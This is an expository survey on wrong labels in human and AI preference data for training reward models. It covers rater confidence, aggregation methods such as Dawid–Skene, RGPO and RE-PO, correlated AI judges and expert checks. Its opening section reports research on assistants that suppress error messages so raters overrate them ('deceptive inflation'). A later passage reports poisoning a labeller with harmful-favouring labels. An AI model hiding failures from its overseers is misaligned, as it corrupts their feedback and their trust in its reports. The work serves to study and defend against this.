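Some patterned errors occur because the rater saw only part of what the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can suppress the error messages in the log the rater reads. A rater who finds no error in the log, and doesn't suspect that one was hidden, prefers the run that hid a failure to the run that reported it. The label is wrong even though the rater has the right values and made no slip.

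Lang and colleagues show that standard training on such labels rewards whatever looks good to the rater. When the resulting behaviour is not truly the best, it involves at least one of two problems. In "deceptive inflation", the AI makes raters overestimate its behaviour more than they would overestimate the best behaviour. In "overjustification", it sacrifices real value to correct an impression that was too low, for example by filling the log with details nobody wants. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

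A general warning that some labels are wrong would not help here, but an account of the rater's beliefs might. Suppose that a clean log leaves the rater 90% sure that the installation succeeded and 10% sure that the assistant skipped it. The label then compares expected values under those beliefs:

P(log 1 preferred to log 2) = σ(β(expected value given log 1 − expected value given log 2))

Here β measures how closely the rater's choices follow the expected values. If the developer knows the rater's beliefs, they can use training to look for values that explain the labels given those beliefs, and attribute the rater's approval to what the rater thought had happened.

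Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour in all four. Training with the belief model produced the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the labels could not determine which behaviour was best.

In the failed case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. The labels therefore determined only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thought each one was. Even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the rater, a reward function that assigns hidden errors a high value can fit the labels as well as one that assigns them a low value. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's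 beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

The method's main limit is its belief model, which requires a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced each observation. No real rater forms such beliefs. In a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume instead that people judge by features. They cite an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a robot hand hovering in front of a ball and thought the hand had grasped it. If the developer knows that the raters believed the ball was grasped, their approval becomes evidence that grasping is good, and the reward model need not learn that hovering is good.

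Nobody has a full list of the features raters use, but Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the true one if a linear map translates its features into the rater's and preserves the rater's mistaken beliefs. They suggest using the internal representations of a large language model. To reproduce the rater's blind spots, a developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model can imitate a person in its output without doing so internally.

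The proposal is simplest when the rater just did not see some of the information. In that case, the developer trains the reward model on the same partial view the rater had, then applies it to the full record. Standard training pairs the full record with a judgement of the partial view, which teaches the reward model to give high scores to things the rater never saw.

Lang and Forré ran no experiments. Their guarantee also requires data varied enough that, for any flaw that can occur, raters recognise it in at least some of the examples. If raters never detect a hidden error, their labels contain no information about how bad it is.

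## Asking raters how sure they are

Raters often know when they are guessing, though they can't report mistakes they never noticed. A form that asks only which answer is better doesn't record when they were guessing. Asking raters how sure they are adds one click per pair, which is far less work than using a second rater or an expert check. Unlike an overall error rate, their replies can also show which labels are doubtful, because raters give one for each label.

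### How much better, and how sure

Preference strength is how much better one answer is than the other, while confidence is how sure the rater is that they chose the better one. If two recipes are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, a rater can be certain that the clean one is better and still call it only slightly better. If two answers give different doses of a medicine, the right one is much better, but a rater who half remembers the dose may be only 60% sure which one is right.

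The Bradley–Terry model uses one number, the score difference, to represent both how much better an answer is and how sure the rater is. This suits raters who waver between similar answers, but it cannot represent the rater in the medicine example, who would say "much better, but I'm not sure".

Most datasets record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters choose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". The last option covers both a rater who sees a trivial difference and one who cannot judge an important one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offered raters three strengths in each direction and no tie, to make them look harder at small differences. The replies had a correlation of 0.90 with the gap between the helpfulness ratings that raters had given the two answers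 separately. This is good evidence that the replies measure perceived quality, but it doesn't show how sure the raters were.

### Three uses of one reply

A developer can turn the reply into a required margin m, a weight w on the loss, or a soft label q, which is a training target between 0 and 1:

required margin: loss = −log σ(z − m), gradient weight = σ(m − z)

weight: loss = −w log σ(z), gradient weight = w σ(−z)

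soft label: loss = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z), gradient weight = q − σ(z)

Take a rater who is 70% sure that A is better. A required margin is an awkward fit, because m is a distance between scores and 70% is a probability, so the table simply assumes m = 1. The gradient weights are:

| Use of the reply | Undecided (z = 0) | z = 0.85 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
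| Required margin, m = 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Weight, w = 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Soft label, q = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.25 |

The soft label moves the model's probability towards 0.7, a margin of 0.85, and lowers the probability if it goes higher. This is the smoothed loss with a separate error rate for each label. A weight of 0.7 multiplies the gradient of the ordinary loss by 0.7 at every margin. If no other label holds the margin back, it keeps growing towards the same extreme as under the ordinary loss, but more slowly.

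Using the stated probability, q, as the weight also gives guesses too much influence. A label from a rater who is 50% sure carries no information about which response is better, yet it would count half as much as a certain one. A weight of 2q − 1 avoids this, because it is 0 at 50%, 0.4 at 70% and 1 at 100%. When the model scores both responses equally, this weight produces exactly the same gradient as the soft label, but unlike the soft label, it keeps widening the gap between the scores without limit.

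That stopping point can be a disadvantage. If every rater is 70% sure on each of 100 similar pairs and 70 of the labels are right, the labels already split 70 to 30, so the ordinary and weighted losses both settle at a margin of 0.85. Soft labels count the doubt twice, because their average target is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which gives a margin of only 0.32. Soft labels therefore help most when a network can fit each label separately, and weights when it has to pool many similar ones. If every rater reported the same confidence, soft labels would smooth every label equally, and weights would only change the size of the training steps.

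Developers who have asked raters how strong their preferences are must convert the answers into probabilities. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for a four-level scale, which correspond to margins of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. But a rater who clicks "slightly better" has not said there is a 25% chance of being wrong. Developers can avoid the conversion by collecting probabilities directly, as Lee and colleagues did, according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025).

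### Margins and weights in practice

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and required larger margins for stronger preferences. This improved the accuracy of its helpfulness model mainly on pairs where the answers clearly differed. This may be because a required margin keeps the model learning from pairs it already ranks correctly. When the model scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, setting m = 3 raises the label's gradient weight from 0.05 to 0.50. When the model scores that answer 3 points lower, the weight rises only from 0.95 to almost 1, so a required margin barely changes the influence of a wrong label that the model already contradicts.

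The margin term also pushed scores towards two extremes, and a larger margin sharpened the split. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the gains had diminished after scaling. The raters' replies might still have been useful if applied differently.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared two of the uses on the same data. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs, using strengths of 1, 2 and 3 either as required margins or as weights. On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and the margin both scored 91.5, and the weights scored 92.7. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss scored 92.7, the margin 93.0 and the weights 93.7. These differences are small, and the team chose among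 checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which adds to the uncertainty. When the team applied the same three variants to DPO, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

The team expects weights to help with wrong labels because raters make more errors when the preference is slight, though they did not measure this. Suppose a third of labels fall at each strength, with error rates of 30% for "slightly better", 15% for "better" and 5% for "much better". Then 17% of all labels are wrong, but with weights of 1, 2 and 3 they carry 12.5% of the total weight. If raters sometimes click the wrong side of the scale regardless of strength, weighting does not reduce those errors' share of the total weight, and a flipped "much better" label counts three times as much as it did without weights.

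The weights also had little to correct in this experiment. Three to five people had judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar replies and discarded pairs with strong disagreement or an average near zero. The strength in this dataset therefore partly reflects consensus, and a single rater's reply might be less informative.

### Learning what the replies mean

*Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids choosing margins or probabilities by hand. It assumes that each reply corresponds to a range of score differences and learns the boundaries between the ranges along with the scores. For a reply whose range runs from a to b,

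P(reply) = σ(b − z) − σ(a − z)

gradient weight = σ(a − z) + σ(b − z) − 1

The weight is zero halfway between the boundaries, so if "slightly better" covers differences from 0.5 to 1.5, the label pulls the margin towards 1. "Much better" has no upper boundary, so if it starts at 3, its weight is σ(3 − z), the same as for a required margin of 3. The method thus sets a target margin for moderate preferences and a required margin for the strongest ones.

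The method does not treat weak preferences as more likely to be wrong. With these boundaries, a "slightly better" label that the model contradicts at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.96, nearly as much as a "much better" label. The middle of the scale means both "about equal" and "unsure", so the method does not use confidence separately.

The researchers trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets. Average RewardBench accuracy across the six combinations was 75.4% with required margins, 76.8% with weights, 73.8% with soft labels and 78.5% with learned boundaries. Learned boundaries beat all three alternatives in only three of the six cases, and each alternative ranked first among the three at least once. With one run per setting, these results are weak evidence for any fixed way of converting preference strength into training targets.

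A separate comparison includes the ordinary loss, which these leave out. A Llama model trained on the same data made 433 errors on RewardBench with the ordinary loss and 282 with learned boundaries. The average margin of those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of that drop may come from a penalty that keeps the boundaries, and therefore the scores, from growing without limit.

The researchers then altered the training labels in two ways. They replaced some with a random choice from the seven-level scale, or moved some one level up or down. About three in seven random replies favour the wrong answer, so making half of the labels random amounts to reversing roughly 21% of them. Accuracy on RewardBench was:

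| Labels altered | Share reversed by random replies | Accuracy, random replies | Accuracy, one-level shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The paper describes performance with 25% random labels as matching the clean baseline. That holds for a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where accuracy was 0.655 against 0.654, but on RewardBench accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Shifting labels by one level did little harm, even when every label was shifted. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The rater's choice of answer mattered far more than the exact strength of the preference.

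The noise tests covered only the learned boundaries, so they cannot show whether asking for preference strength protects a reward model better than plain labels. The tests also assigned random strengths to the random errors. Strength would be a more useful warning of errors if real ones were concentrated among slight preferences.

### Do raters know when they are wrong?

A rater is calibrated if labels given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The evidence on human raters is indirect, because it comes from asking them how strongly they prefer one response over another and mostly measures agreement rather than correctness.

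The safety reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with 94.3% of the raters' "significantly better" labels on held-out safety comparisons. Agreement fell to 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for "negligibly better/unsure". The helpfulness model's agreement on helpfulness comparisons fell from 80.7% to 54.7% across the same range of labels. Raters also agreed with one another more often when the answers were more distinct.

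If the safety model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', at most 5.7% of the strongest safety labels can be flipped, since even a perfect model would disagree with every flipped label. Agreement of 55% on the weakest labels could mean that many of them are wrong, that the answers are almost equally good, or that the model cannot tell the answers apart.

How strongly raters say they prefer an answer therefore seems to be related to how reliable their labels are. But these figures do not compare raters' stated confidence with how often they chose a known correct answer. A reward model trained on the raters' labels can also agree with them because it has learned their mistakes.

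A developer can test raters' calibration by having a better judge check a random sample of labels at each confidence level. If labels marked "95% sure" are right only 75% of the time, the soft label should be 0.75, which lowers the margin from 2.9 to 1.1. Checking 200 labels per level would estimate an accuracy of 75% to within about 6 points. After this correction, raters' stated confidence is useful as long as it sorts the labels by reliability, even if the percentages are wrong.

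### Using a model's confidence instead

Some teams get the estimate from reward models instead of asking raters. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases its required margins on a reward model's confidence to save the cost of human ratings. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same labels in different orders and used their average margin as the strength of each preference.

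The average margins were a good way to find suspicious labels in HH-RLHF. One rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of practical advice on studying for a test, and that label had an average margin of −5.86. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the held-out labels in the group with the highest average margins, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest group.

The team then used σ(average margin) as a soft label. For the study question this is about 0.003, so training almost completely reverses the rater's choice. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward model beat those trained with an ordinary one on 69 of 100 harmlessness prompts and lost on 7. On helpfulness prompts, they won 24 and lost 16. Reversing the 10% of labels with the lowest averages did nearly as well on harmlessness, with 66 wins and 10 losses. On Arena-Hard the two methods scored 55.3 and 55.2, against 50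 for ordinary training. Most of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the worst labels, and less from softening the rest. The method also has the same blind spot as the mixture loss, because all ten models learned from the labels they were used to check.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, let a small model replace the raters on most of the data. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, as a reward model on 30% of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. Its confidence was the size of the difference between its two scores. They used these labels to train a model ten times as large with DPO, then measured how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before DPO. Averaged over three versions of HH-RLHF, the results in percent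 were:

| Labels used for DPO | OPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Small model's most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| All of the small model's labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |

Replacing human labels with the small model's labels accounts for 1.0 of the 4.3 points gained with OPT and 0.4 of the 6.4 gained with Qwen, another family of models. The rest comes from keeping only the confident labels. Those labels may be more accurate, but they may also belong to easier pairs, where the better answer is obvious and gives a clearer training signal. The study doesn't include a run on the human labels for the same 30% of pairs, which would separate these two explanations, or a run on a random 30%, which would show whether five passes over fewer pairs simply cause less overfitting.

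Two findings suggest that easier examples are not the whole explanation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that training only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences did not produce the best reward model, apparently because the model overfitted. Afzali and colleagues did better when they kept every pair and weighted it by 2q − 1, where q is the small model's probability for its own choice. This raised the average from 70.0% to 71.8% with OPT and from 66.9% to 72.7% with Qwen, so the less confident pairs were still useful. Weighting by q itself gave only 69.4% with Qwen, as one would expect if guesses then count too much.

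The advantage over human labels is less certain. In the comparison above, human labels scored 64.4% with OPT and 61.8% with Qwen on the combined HH-RLHF data. In another comparison in the same paper, apparently with the same models and data, they scored 71.5% and 71.1%. The most confident 30% scored 67.7% and 71.3%, which would lose to those higher scores with OPT and roughly tie with Qwen. The starting models also differ, because each was first trained to imitate the answers that its own set of labels preferred, and a poor starting model is easier to improve on.

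Confidence can also stop being informative when the answers change. In a further test, the small model judged new answers that the larger model wrote during training, which were unlike any the small model had learned from. Weighting by confidence did not help. On HH-RLHF it scored 55.1%, compared with 56.3% when confidence was ignored, while a different reward model of similar size reached 85.3%.

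### When confident raters share a bias

Whether confidence ratings help with patterned errors depends on how sure raters are when they make them. In the earlier example of 200 simple questions, raters wrongly prefer the longer answer 120 times and correctly prefer the shorter one 80 times. Assuming any single error rate below 50% would still leave the longer answer ranked first. But suppose the raters who choose the longer answer are only 55% sure and the others are 90% sure. If each label is weighted by 2q − 1, where q is the rater's confidence, the wrong labels have a total weight of 12 and the right ones 64, so the shorter answer ranks first.

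If length itself makes raters confident, the result is the opposite. Suppose raters who choose the longer answer are 90% sure, while those who choose the shorter one are 60% sure and worry that they have missed something. The wrong labels then have a total weight of 96, against 16 for the right ones, and the margin in the wrong direction grows from 0.41 to 1.79. Soft labels also make the error worse, but by less, raising the margin to 0.85.

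A calibration check could miss this. Suppose that, in the full set of 1,000 pairs, raters are also 90% sure of all 800 labels outside the simple questions, and that 95% of those labels are correct. Overall, 83% of the "90% sure" labels are correct, which looks like mild overconfidence, but every "90% sure" label on a simple question is wrong. To find the problem, the developer has to check calibration separately for each kind of pair, and must already suspect which kinds matter.

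A model trained to label by biased raters can learn their bias along with their confidence. Afzali and colleagues tested this by adding reversed labels that favoured harmful answers to the small model's training data. As the share of such labels rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model's harmlessness score fell from 70.1% to 62.2% without confidence weights and from 69.3% to 65.1% with them. Weighting made the drop smaller, but the small model still increasingly preferred harmful answers and passed that preference on to the larger model.

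## Using repeated labels to find out whom to trust

Other raters can expose mistakes that a rater never noticed. If several people label the same pairs, who agrees with whom indicates how accurate each person is, even though nobody knows the correct labels.

### Overruling a majority

Suppose one rater, who is right 90% of the time, prefers answer A, and two raters, who are each right 60% of the time, prefer B. If they err independently, the first vote favors A by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1. Each of the other votes favors B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1, and together they favor it by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 2.25 for A, so A is the better answer with probability 0.8, even though most of the raters chose B. A developer who knew only the raters' average error rate of 30% would put that probability at 0.3.

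Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find the accuracies without an answer key. Their problem was patient records, where different doctors may record different answers for the same patient. For preference labels, the method works like this:

1. Guess the correct label for each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the guesses.
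3. Recalculate the probability of each label from the votes and the estimated accuracies, as in the example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, counting a label that is 70% likely to be right as 0.7 of a match.

If the three raters in the example label many pairs, the good rater matches the majority vote 82% of the time and the other two match it 76% of the time. If those rates are taken as the raters' accuracies, the good rater has a 31% chance of being right when the other two both disagree with them, so the majority still wins. Further rounds of re-estimating the accuracies raise this chance to 41%, 45%, 48%, just under 50% and then 51%, at which point the good rater prevails. With enough data, the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", ends at the correct 80%.

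The method works because the good rater agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, while those two agree with each other only 52% of the time. If all three raters are better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce these figures. The method needs at least three raters, because a single agreement rate between two people fits many combinations of accuracies.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each correct answer. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that a rater with a predictable bias can still be informative, but one who answers the same way regardless of the truth adds nothing. They applied the method to word-meaning labels from up to 25 crowd workers per item, which cost less than half as much to collect as conventional annotation.

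### Combining several votes before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to preference labels, in an approach called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The correct label and the rater's label can each be A, B or a tie, so RGPO estimates nine probabilities for each rater, such as the chance of calling a tie when A is better.

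RGPO uses these estimates to find the most probable label for each pair and trains on it, dropping the pair if that label is a tie. It then multiplies the loss by a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. With the default setting, the weight is 0.50 for an evenly split pair and 0.88 for a unanimous one, so a disputed pair keeps more than half the influence of an undisputed one. In the three-rater example, RGPO would train on A with a weight of 0.51.

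The team used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, from 227 identified raters. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the team treated all the labels listed first for their pairs as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. These constructed raters had different rating habits, but a reliability score for a position in a list is hard to interpret.

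Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with DPO and two related methods, on two models and both datasets. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, in all 12 cases after adjustment for length. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 11.7 points. The largest came in a case where ordinary training had left the model worse than no training at all. For DPO with a Llama model on MultiPref, the team also tested the parts of the method separately, with these win rates in percent:

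| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Same, without labels the raters were unsure of | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels. The method may have helped by finding the better raters, but it also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% and so trained on 19% fewer pairs, which could explain the gain instead. The study doesn't include a run that counted all raters equally and dropped the same number of closely split pairs, which would separate the two explanations. The reliability scores were also uncertain for some raters. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest scores mainly to raters who had labelled very few pairs.

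### Using the model as the second opinion

RE-PO (Cao et al., ICLR 2026) can estimate a rater's reliability even when each pair has only one label, by comparing the rater's labels with the model's own scores. It uses the mixture loss with a separate error rate for each rater. When the model mildly contradicts a label, at a margin of −1, a label from a 90% reliable rater has a 77% chance of being right and a gradient weight of 0.50. For a 60% reliable rater, the chance is 36% and the weight is 0.09. At 50% reliability the weight is zero at every margin, and below 50% the label moves the model toward the response the rater rejected. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* applies the same scale to individual comparisons instead of raters.

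RE-PO starts every rater at the same reliability, 90% in the main experiments, and adjusts the estimates after each small batch of training. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Training data | Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | Smoothed loss | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | Unbiased loss | 28.1 | 37.3 |
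| UltraFeedback prompts | RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |
| MultiPref | DPO | 28.8 | 36.7 |
| MultiPref | RE-PO | 31.8 | 41.1 |

The headline gain of 7.0 points, for Mistral on UltraFeedback, did not come from learning which raters to trust. UltraFeedback doesn't identify its raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's, and RE-PO learned a single error rate. The gain also depends on the starting reliability, falling from 7.0 points at 90% to between 2.4 and 2.9 points at 55%, 75% or 99%.

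Only the MultiPref experiment tests learning a separate reliability for each rater. RE-PO estimated that most of the 227 raters were close to 100% reliable and a minority were well below that. The gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points persisted when a different language model was the judge, but they were measured only against ordinary DPO. A single learned rate also helped on UltraFeedback, so a run on MultiPref with one shared rate is needed to show whether telling the raters apart adds anything.

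In one example of an error RE-PO can catch, the prompt asked for the topic of a text about a film, as a number and nothing else. Both answers began with the correct number, 13, but the one labelled better continued with a string of invented exercises. RE-PO gave that label a 4% chance of being right.

In a controlled test, Cao and colleagues added errors to one of two copies of a dataset, and the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones. They also prove that the estimates converge to the right values if the model already predicts the true preferences. They concede that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust the wrong labels.

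### When most raters share a mistake

These methods measure how often a rater agrees with other raters, or with a model that learned from them, and treat that agreement as accuracy. If the two weaker of the three raters in the first example always gave the same answer, they would agree with each other 100% of the time and with the good rater 58% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method would fit these figures perfectly by estimating that the two weak raters are always right and the good one is right 58% of the time.

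A shared bias has the same effect. Suppose five raters label 1,000 pairs, and each is right 95% of the time on 800 of them. On the other 200, all simple questions, four raters always choose the longer, worse answer and the fifth always chooses the shorter, better one. The fifth rater is right 96% of the time overall and the others 76%. The method would estimate almost exactly the reverse, because it treats the four matching votes on the simple questions as almost certainly correct. RE-PO would make a similar mistake once the model had learned to prefer long answers.

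AI raters can share a model family, training data and prompts, as *JABER* (2026) notes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of k judges provides when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.44, so they were worth about two independent votes. Dawid and Skene's method was right 92.7% of the time, the same as a simple majority, while the best single judge reached 95.5%. In another test, where the judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the method was right 70.7% of the time and a majority vote 72.0%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of those 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about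 0.02% of the items they agreed on. People seem to be more independent, since a rougher estimate found that panels of ten were worth four to six votes.

Accurate judges can still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example where knowing each judge's accuracy is not enough. Two of the three judges share training data and prompts, and a calculation that uses the correct accuracies but assumes independent errors picks the wrong label.

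### Minority tastes counted as errors

Raters who want something different from the majority look unreliable even if they never make a mistake. Suppose seven of ten raters like detailed answers and three like short ones. They all agree on half the pairs, and on the other half they split seven to three over length. Dawid and Skene's method estimates that the seven are right 100% of the time and the three 50%, which is no better than chance. The ordinary loss would represent the split as a margin of 0.85, but the estimated labels favour the detailed answer on every pair in the second half, so the margin can grow without limit.

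RGPO's agreement weights soften this only a little. A pair whose labels split seven to three would get a weight of 0.66, three quarters of the weight of a unanimous pair. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and not meant as the one correct answer, but the training still treats it as correct.

This matters for their results because Zhang and colleagues had linked most of the disagreement in the same two datasets to things such as length, and much less to errors in the answers. Much of what RGPO counts as unreliability is therefore probably a difference in taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also questions the assumption of a fixed preference, because a rater's labels may shift with their state and with what they have seen before. Datasets usually don't record either of these.

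A developer can check for this before discounting anyone by measuring how often the low-rated raters agree with one another. The three raters who like short answers always agree, whereas three careless raters who are right half the time would agree only about half the time. Low-rated raters who agree with one another may need their own reward model, though they could also share a mistake.

### A second label, a new pair or an expert check

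With money for one more judgement, a developer can have someone label a new pair, get a second label for an old one, or ask an expert to check it. A rough comparison is possible with the measure from the discussion of corrected losses, by which a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one. Assume that each pair has one correct label, that raters err independently and that the expert is always right. Two conflicting labels cancel, and two that agree are more reliable than one. The gains, in clean labels, are:

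| Purchase | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label on a new pair | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Second label on an old pair | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Expert check of a random labelled pair | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Expert check of a pair with conflicting labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When raters are accurate, labelling new pairs is better than relabelling old ones. At an error rate of 40%, a second label is worth nearly as much as a new pair and saves the cost of producing one. Research on other kinds of labels has reached similar conclusions. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that when examples are cheap and workers are good enough, labelling many examples once is better than labelling a few repeatedly. In simulations with a robot navigation dataset, *ActiveLab* (2023) found relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box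 Twice?* (2023), a study of labelled objects in images, concludes that repeated labels are worth their cost only if the training method models the individual raters.

The table doesn't show what repeated labels reveal about the raters. By the same measure, a label from a 90% accurate rater is worth 16 labels from a 60% accurate one, so it helps to know which raters are accurate, as Liu and colleagues also stress. Giving raters some items with known answers is another way to find out. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) does this, then collects labels on each image until the combined answer is certain enough. A hundred known-answer items would measure an 80% accurate rater's accuracy to within about 8 percentage points. Testing MultiPref's 227 raters this way would take 22,700 extra labels, more than half as many as the dataset contains, so the approach suits small teams whose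 members each label a lot.

At a 20% error rate, an expert check of a conflicting pair is worth about as much as labels on 2.8 new pairs. If the errors are random and an expert costs ten times as much as a rater, a developer should buy labels on new pairs instead. If the raters share a bias, more of their labels won't correct it. In the five-rater example, an expert who checked 100 random pairs would find the fifth rater right on about 96 and each of the others right on about 76, which reverses the method's ranking. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set for finding the mistakes that AI judges share.

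The closest evidence for reward models comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and automated checking. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a starting set brought almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 pairs from the checked data beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at $0.10 to $0.70 per annotation, and software curated tens of millions more. The checking also changed which pairs went into training, so corrected labels may account for only part of the gain.

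## Telling a language model in words that its labels may be wrong

A developer can include the sentence "some of these labels are wrong" in the instructions to an AI judge, beside labelled examples in a prompt, or in the training data. This costs almost nothing compared with paying an expert to check labels. A language model may be able to use the meaning of the sentence, whereas a loss function can only take a number.

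### What a reward model can do with a sentence

Most reward models are language models that return a score instead of text, so a developer can add a sentence to every training record saying that some labels may be wrong. The loss and the gradient weights still depend only on the margin, which is the difference between the scores of the two responses. The network may represent the sentence's meaning, but nothing in training rewards it for giving some labels less weight. Because the sentence is the same on every record, it also doesn't indicate which labels are wrong.

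A note is more useful if it varies with the quality of the labels. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels on clear-cut pairs. An expert has checked 500 of them, leaving 2% of those wrong, while 30% of the other 500 are wrong. Without any note, a model trained with the ordinary loss learns a margin of 1.66 for all the pairs. If each record is marked "checked" or "unchecked", the model can learn a margin of 3.89 for checked pairs and 0.85 for unchecked ones. The developer then attaches "checked" to every new answer the model scores.

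A note on whether a label was checked changes only the size of the margins if the errors are random, but can also change the ranking if they follow a pattern. Suppose unchecked labels on simple questions favour the longer answer and checked ones favour the shorter. The model can learn both preferences and use the note to apply the one from the checked labels. But unless the checked records include some simple questions, the model has to generalise from what checking changed on other kinds of question.

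### Wrong labels in a prompt

An AI judge that answers in words could act on a warning without further training. Developers often put a few labelled examples in such a judge's prompt, and it infers from them how to label the next case. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested the effect of random labels on the examples in a prompt. They gave Llama-2-70B sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Its accuracy stayed roughly constant until 60% of the labels were random, but the probability it gave to correct answers fell at 20%, the smallest share they tried. With two options, a random label is right about half the time, so about 30% and 10% of the labels were wrong at these levels. When all the labels were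 random and the prompt held as many examples as it could, accuracy was 35 points lower than with correct labels.

The model probably tolerated so many errors because it could already recognise a positive review. It would have less prior knowledge to rely on if the examples were meant to teach it an unfamiliar standard, such as one company's preferences for answers.

Even without a warning, language models can also discount a single label. In another test, Kossen and colleagues included the sentence that the model had to label among ten examples. The models did not always copy the sentence's label when it appeared once, but they did when it appeared four times with the same label. Examples near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones.

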